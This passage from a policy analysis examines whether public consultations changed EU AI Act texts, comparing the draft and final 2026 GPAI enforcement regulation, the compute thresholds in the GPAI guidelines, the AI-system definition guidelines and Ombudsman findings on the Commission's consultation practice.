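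Yet Andrews reported that same July that the Commission was refusing to delay enforcement. It changed its mind within the next four months. The call for evidence fell in that period, but so did more lobbying and further delays to standards. The critics are therefore right that the Commission had chosen its general direction before it asked anyone. It is less clear whether the Commission had also decided by mid-September to delay enforcement.

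The omnibus is also an unusual case because it changed the law. That is a political decision, and heads of government and large employers probably have more influence over it than people who respond to an online consultation. Officials writing guidelines have a fixed law to interpret and many small questions to settle on which no minister has an opinion. Evidence that the Commission had already decided on simplification does not show that it had already decided, for example, whether a particular recruitment tool is high-risk.

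### Urgent proposals and the Ombudsman

The critics' best official support comes from three Commission proposals outside AI. These were to weaken rules on corporate sustainability (in an earlier omnibus), strengthen the law against migrant smuggling, and relax environmental conditions on farmers. The Commission called all three urgent and skipped the impact assessments and public consultations. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration.

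The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) reports that, on the farming proposal, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations and published its supporting analysis seven months after the law had passed. On the sustainability proposal, the Commission invited selected stakeholders, most of them from industry, to meetings in February 2025, and could not explain how it had chosen them. Its own departments had less than 24 hours, from Friday evening to Saturday, to comment on that proposal.

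The Commission answered that its consultation rules are not binding law. It argued that they are tools for departments to apply in proportion to the case, with exceptions for urgency. Anjinho accepted that this is written in the rules, but replied that an institution limits its discretion when it publishes rules for its own conduct. Under EU case law, it then needs good reasons to depart from them. She also objected that the Commission had treated political priorities as emergencies, which would let its leaders call any proposal urgent.

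In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and explain future exceptions, and to reflect on "more transparent parameters" for urgency. Its April policy paper listed four parameters, including "political context", which Anjinho found too vague. She nevertheless closed the cases on 23 June 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she concluded that she could not judge the promised changes until the Commission had revised its rules and applied them.

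The complainants' victory had few practical effects. The Ombudsman can criticise and recommend, but she cannot annul a proposal or order a new consultation. The farming complaint reached her in July 2024, two months after the law had passed, and her final decision came almost two years later.

Her June decision is relevant to the AI omnibus, although she did not investigate it. She doubted that a call for evidence is enough consultation for an urgent proposal, because it comes when the public knows little about the options. She wrote that people should also be able to comment once the Commission has worked out what it prefers. People who answered the omnibus call in autumn 2025 knew that the Commission wanted simpler AI rules, but they had no dates or draft amendments to comment on until after the Commission had adopted its proposal.

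## Whether submissions have changed the texts

People disagree about whether answering consultations is worthwhile, and anyone can partly check by comparing the drafts with the final texts. The final texts should differ in ways that respondents asked for if comments matter, and should be much the same as the drafts if officials had already made up their minds.

The way to check for influence is to compare the draft, the submissions and the final text. A change that matches a submission doesn't prove that the submission caused it, because many respondents may have asked for the same thing, member states comment too, and officials sometimes spot their own mistakes. Respondents whose requests were refused may still have had influence, by helping to save a clause that others wanted deleted or by winning concessions before the draft was published. The best evidence is an unusual request that officials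 followed closely and had no other obvious reason to grant.

### The rules on testing and fining GPAI providers

The implementing act on GPAI models suits this test well because the public saw a full draft and several organisations commented on it article by article. The Commission published the draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final text on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials had 102 days after comments closed to read them, redraft, and get the opinion of the committee of member states.

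National governments had an earlier chance to comment. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that their officials would discuss the procedures on 15 December, three months before the public draft.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) accepted that an implementing act leaves limited room for substantive change, and kept its comments narrow. FLI's submission, by Uuk, asked for more change, as did two industry associations. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) covered the whole draft, while BSA (2026), a software association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, focused on access to models.

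The table compares their main requests with the two texts. The draft wording comes from the submissions and from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), which quoted the draft at length.

| Subject | March draft | Request | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them | FLI: public declarations covering three years | Declaration required; no period or publication specified |
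| Removing experts | No rule | FLI: compulsory if independence is compromised | Commission "may" end the appointment |
| Providers' objections to experts | No rule | CCIA: a formal right to object | Providers may send "reasoned observations" |
| Experts' later jobs | No rule | FLI: 12-month bar on ties with providers | No rule |
| Source code and model weights | Included in possible access | BSA: remove both | Both kept |
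| Employee-level access | Included | BSA: remove | Kept, with "not limited to" in front of it |
| Models without safeguards | Not mentioned | FLI: mention them explicitly | Not mentioned |
| Logging of the Commission's tests | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | FLI: keep the clause; CCIA and BSA: delete it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Live data sharing | Commission sets the method | CCIA: delete, or consult the provider | Commission may first invite the provider's proposals |
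| Length of evaluations | No rule | FLI: longer for complex or risky models | No rule |
| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | FLI: at any stage; CCIA: delete | Unchanged |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | CCIA: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Oral hearing | None | BSA: a right to one | None |
| Reopening closed cases | "At any time" | CCIA: only on significant new evidence | "At any time" gone, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
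| Complainants' identity | No explicit protection | FLI: confidential by default | No explicit protection |
| Periodic penalty payments | Mentioned, without rules | FLI: add grounds, procedure and maximum | Mentioned, without rules |
| Publishing findings | No rule | FLI: redacted summaries | No rule |

#### Experts

FLI's best result was on the rules for outside experts who may test models for the Commission. Uuk had pointed out that the draft did not require these experts to declare their interests, although members of the AI Act's scientific panel already had to. The final text requires every appointed expert to make a declaration of interest, and defines it by reference to the article that binds the panel.

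Few results match a request this closely. But the Commission had written the scientific panel rules a year earlier, so officials could have noticed the gap themselves, and other respondents may also have pointed it out.

FLI got only the least demanding part of what it wanted. The regulation does not itself require the declarations to be published or specify how many years they must cover. The check on past contracts now covers "at least" 12 months, instead of exactly 12 as in the draft. An expert may still take a job with a provider the day after finishing an evaluation. The rule is stricter for outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's file for a provider. For three years after the investigation, they must report any job with that provider or with another company in the same markets.

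The new power to remove experts gives FLI part of what it wanted. FLI wanted the Commission to be obliged to dismiss an expert who had lost their independence or hidden a serious conflict of interest. The Commission instead made dismissal optional and set a high bar, requiring that a change put the expert's independence into "serious doubt". Another ground comes close to what CCIA wanted. A provider can now send reasoned observations about an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

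A wrong cross-reference suggests that officials were still changing this article late in the drafting. The clause on dismissal refers to observations under paragraph 4, but they are in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 applies Article 78(2) of the AI Act, on cybersecurity, to the experts. CCIA had complained that the draft ignored that provision. Officials probably inserted paragraph 4 and forgot to correct the cross-reference, though others may also have asked for the addition.

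#### Procedure

CCIA called 14 days "disproportionately tight" for a provider to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and asked for at least 28. The final minimum is 21 days, halfway between the two. This looks like a compromise, but not necessarily with CCIA. Any company that might face a fine would want more time, and a government with such companies might well have pressed for it in committee.

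The change to live data sharing is less dramatic but better evidence that submissions changed the text. The draft let the Commission define how providers must share real-time information through an API, the interface through which one program uses another. CCIA wanted the Commission to delete the paragraph or, failing that, to consult the provider about the method. The final text adds that the Commission "may invite the provider to propose other methods". Few ministers are likely to have raised such a technical point, which appears in the fourth paragraph of an article on document transmission.

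CCIA also complained that the Commission only had to "take into account" whether an expert had security protocols, and asked for a strict requirement that officials would verify. The final wording is "take into account and assess", a change that may make little difference.

Several other procedural requests failed outright. Providers' observations are still limited to 50 pages, with no waiver for complex cases. Providers have one week to object before the Commission discloses information they consider confidential. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent official to oversee it, both standard in competition cases, and got neither.

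#### Access to models

Industry had the least success on access to models, which is probably the most important subject. BSA argued that handing over model weights would create a security risk and that the Commission could do its work through a controlled API or a secure testing environment. It also wanted the Commission to be able to inspect a model's system state but not modify it. The final text keeps the provisions on access to weights and source code and the power to modify the system state. Officials even widened the clause on employee-level access, which both associations had objected to, so that access may include all levels that a provider's employees have but "is not limited to" them.

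Providers did get one limit in the final text, which requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had complained that the draft contained no test tying access to purpose. According to PPC Land, the consultancy AI & Partners had made a similar point on the first day of the consultation, asking for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". "Appropriate" is an easier standard for the Commission to meet than that. The final text also requires providers to remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an evaluation.

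These two changes may also have partly met another of FLI's requests. Uuk wanted the Commission to have explicit access to models before developers add their safeguards, because an evaluation of the finished product can miss what the underlying model can do. The regulation does not mention these earlier versions, but a developer's own staff normally work with them, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access covers them. A provider could dispute that, which is why FLI wanted the regulation to state it explicitly.

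Both associations asked officials to delete the power to make providers switch off logging. BSA said that logs let a provider check that the Commission used its access only for the stated purpose, and CCIA said the power conflicted with the Act's cybersecurity duties. The Commission kept the power but dropped the words "and remove". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* also includes those words in its summary of the draft, so the text did change. The change presumably spares providers from dismantling their logging systems for a test.

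All five provisions that FLI had asked the Commission to keep remained: broad access, the logging power, interim measures, a hearing for complainants before a case closes, and the limitation periods for fines. CCIA had asked officials to delete or restrict each of them. FLI probably deserves little credit for this, since officials had written these powers for themselves and had strong reasons to defend them. With FLI's submission, though, they could tell the committee that not everyone outside the Commission objected.

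#### What FLI did not get

Five of FLI's seven recommendations led to no visible change in the text. The Commission can still order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, and the text does not expressly confirm that they can apply to models already on sale. CCIA argued that the Act gave the Commission no power to order interim measures for models at all and, failing that, asked for a right to be heard, but neither request changed the text.

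The final regulation also does not address publishing evaluation results, outsiders submitting evidence during proceedings, or how long an evaluation should last. An access decision must now include a time limit, but this is the deadline for the provider to give access to the model. Complainants have no explicit right to confidentiality, though they could try to rely on the general protection for "other confidential information".

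The limitation rules mention periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but neither the regulation nor the Act's article on GPAI fines has rules for imposing them. The Parliament and the Council did create such payments for certain AI systems in the same month, through the digital omnibus. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) places them in the new Article 75c of the Act. This suggests that FLI had identified a real problem but asked the wrong institution to solve it.

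The Commission then had to write procedural rules for those AI systems as well, including systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It took comments on the draft from 12 October to 9 November 2026. The draft reused much of the July text, including the rule that only outside advisers get full access to the file and the five-year time limit for imposing fines, which investigative steps can restart, up to a maximum of ten years.

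The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the safeguards on file access and the limitation periods, but asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The request on third parties resembles the institute's April request on complainants, who may depend commercially on the company they report. As of early December there is no final text, so it is not yet known whether this second attempt succeeded.

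### The compute thresholds for GPAI models

The GPAI guidelines changed more than the implementing act did, and on a more consequential question. In April 2025 the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for classifying a model as general-purpose. In July it set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^23, according to PPC Land. It kept compute as the main test, despite any requests to abandon it.

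The July guidelines justified 10^23 as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data. Recital 98 of the Act also uses a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

This reason does not explain the change well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A billion-parameter model would then need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 operations and 17 trillion to reach 10^23. Both are large amounts of data, so the recital is compatible with either threshold, and something else must have persuaded officials to choose the higher one.

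The threshold for companies that modify someone else's model rose even more. In April the Commission suggested that a modifier would become a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the general threshold, or about 3 × 10^21 operations. In July it replaced this fixed amount with a third of the compute used to train the original model. The effect depends on the size of that model:

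| Compute used for the original model | April trigger | July trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | About 3 × 10^21 | About 3 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 operations | About 3 × 10^21 | About 3 × 10^24 |

The trigger therefore rose about a thousandfold for a company adapting one of the largest models. Under the April proposal, fine-tuning with 0.03% of the original model's compute could have been enough. The Commission acknowledged in July that few modifications would currently meet the new criterion. If whoever modifies a model does not know the original model's compute, the guidelines set the trigger at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

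Officials changed both April figures within eight weeks of the consultation closing, which is good evidence that draft thresholds can change. The changes spared many European firms that adapt other companies' models. Those firms had an obvious motive to ask for them, but so did governments that wanted lighter rules, and the Commission was already turning towards simplification, so the changes are poor evidence of who influenced the decision.

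### The definition of an AI system

Respondents to the 2024 consultation worried that the Act's definition of an AI system would cover ordinary software. In response, the guidelines of 6 February 2025 exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a database; simple statistical predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average; classical heuristics; and certain systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods.

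The exclusions in the final text match the replies, but officials could have written them without the consultation. Recital 12 had already distinguished AI from simpler traditional software, so they would have had to say where the line ran anyway. The Commission published no draft to compare with the final text, so outsiders cannot tell which exclusions officials had planned before they read the replies.

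The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had wanted officials to presume that algorithmic systems were covered, but the guidelines did nearly the opposite. Their exclusions also created uncertainty. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the established methods, yet banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. A reply about one such scoring system would have been more useful to officials than another general warning about ordinary software.

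CEPS's analysis of the replies came out in May 2025, three months after the guidelines. Officials may have seen its results earlier, but respondents could not compare the guidelines with a systematic account of everyone's requests until the text was final.

### Influence across many consultations

Single cases leave too many possible explanations, so political scientists compare large numbers of them. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covers 56 policy issues and 2,696 interest groups. Klüver used software that estimates a text's position from how often particular words occur, and placed the groups' consultation submissions, the Commission's early position and the eventual policy on a common scale. The study counted a group as successful if the policy moved closer to what the group wanted.

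Klüver found that lobbying success depended more on coalitions than on individual lobbyists. A coalition is everyone lobbying in the same direction on an issue, whether or not they coordinate. Groups did better when their side supplied more information, had more citizens behind it and had more economic power. On this evidence, a well-informed submission from a small organisation can help, but mostly by adding to what its side provides.

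*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, examined 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 organisations. It found that business was less successful than citizen groups overall, which is evidence against the idea of industry dominance. Many of the proposals tightened regulation, which the Commission and the Parliament tended to favour, so companies were often defending a status quo that the institutions wanted to change. Business did better where there was little conflict.

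Both studies concern proposals for legislation, whereas most AI Act consultations are about how to apply an existing law. Such consultations attract less public attention, which may favour business. A method that places whole documents on one scale would also miss most of the changes to the GPAI procedure rules, where the gains were an extra week and a form for declaring interests.
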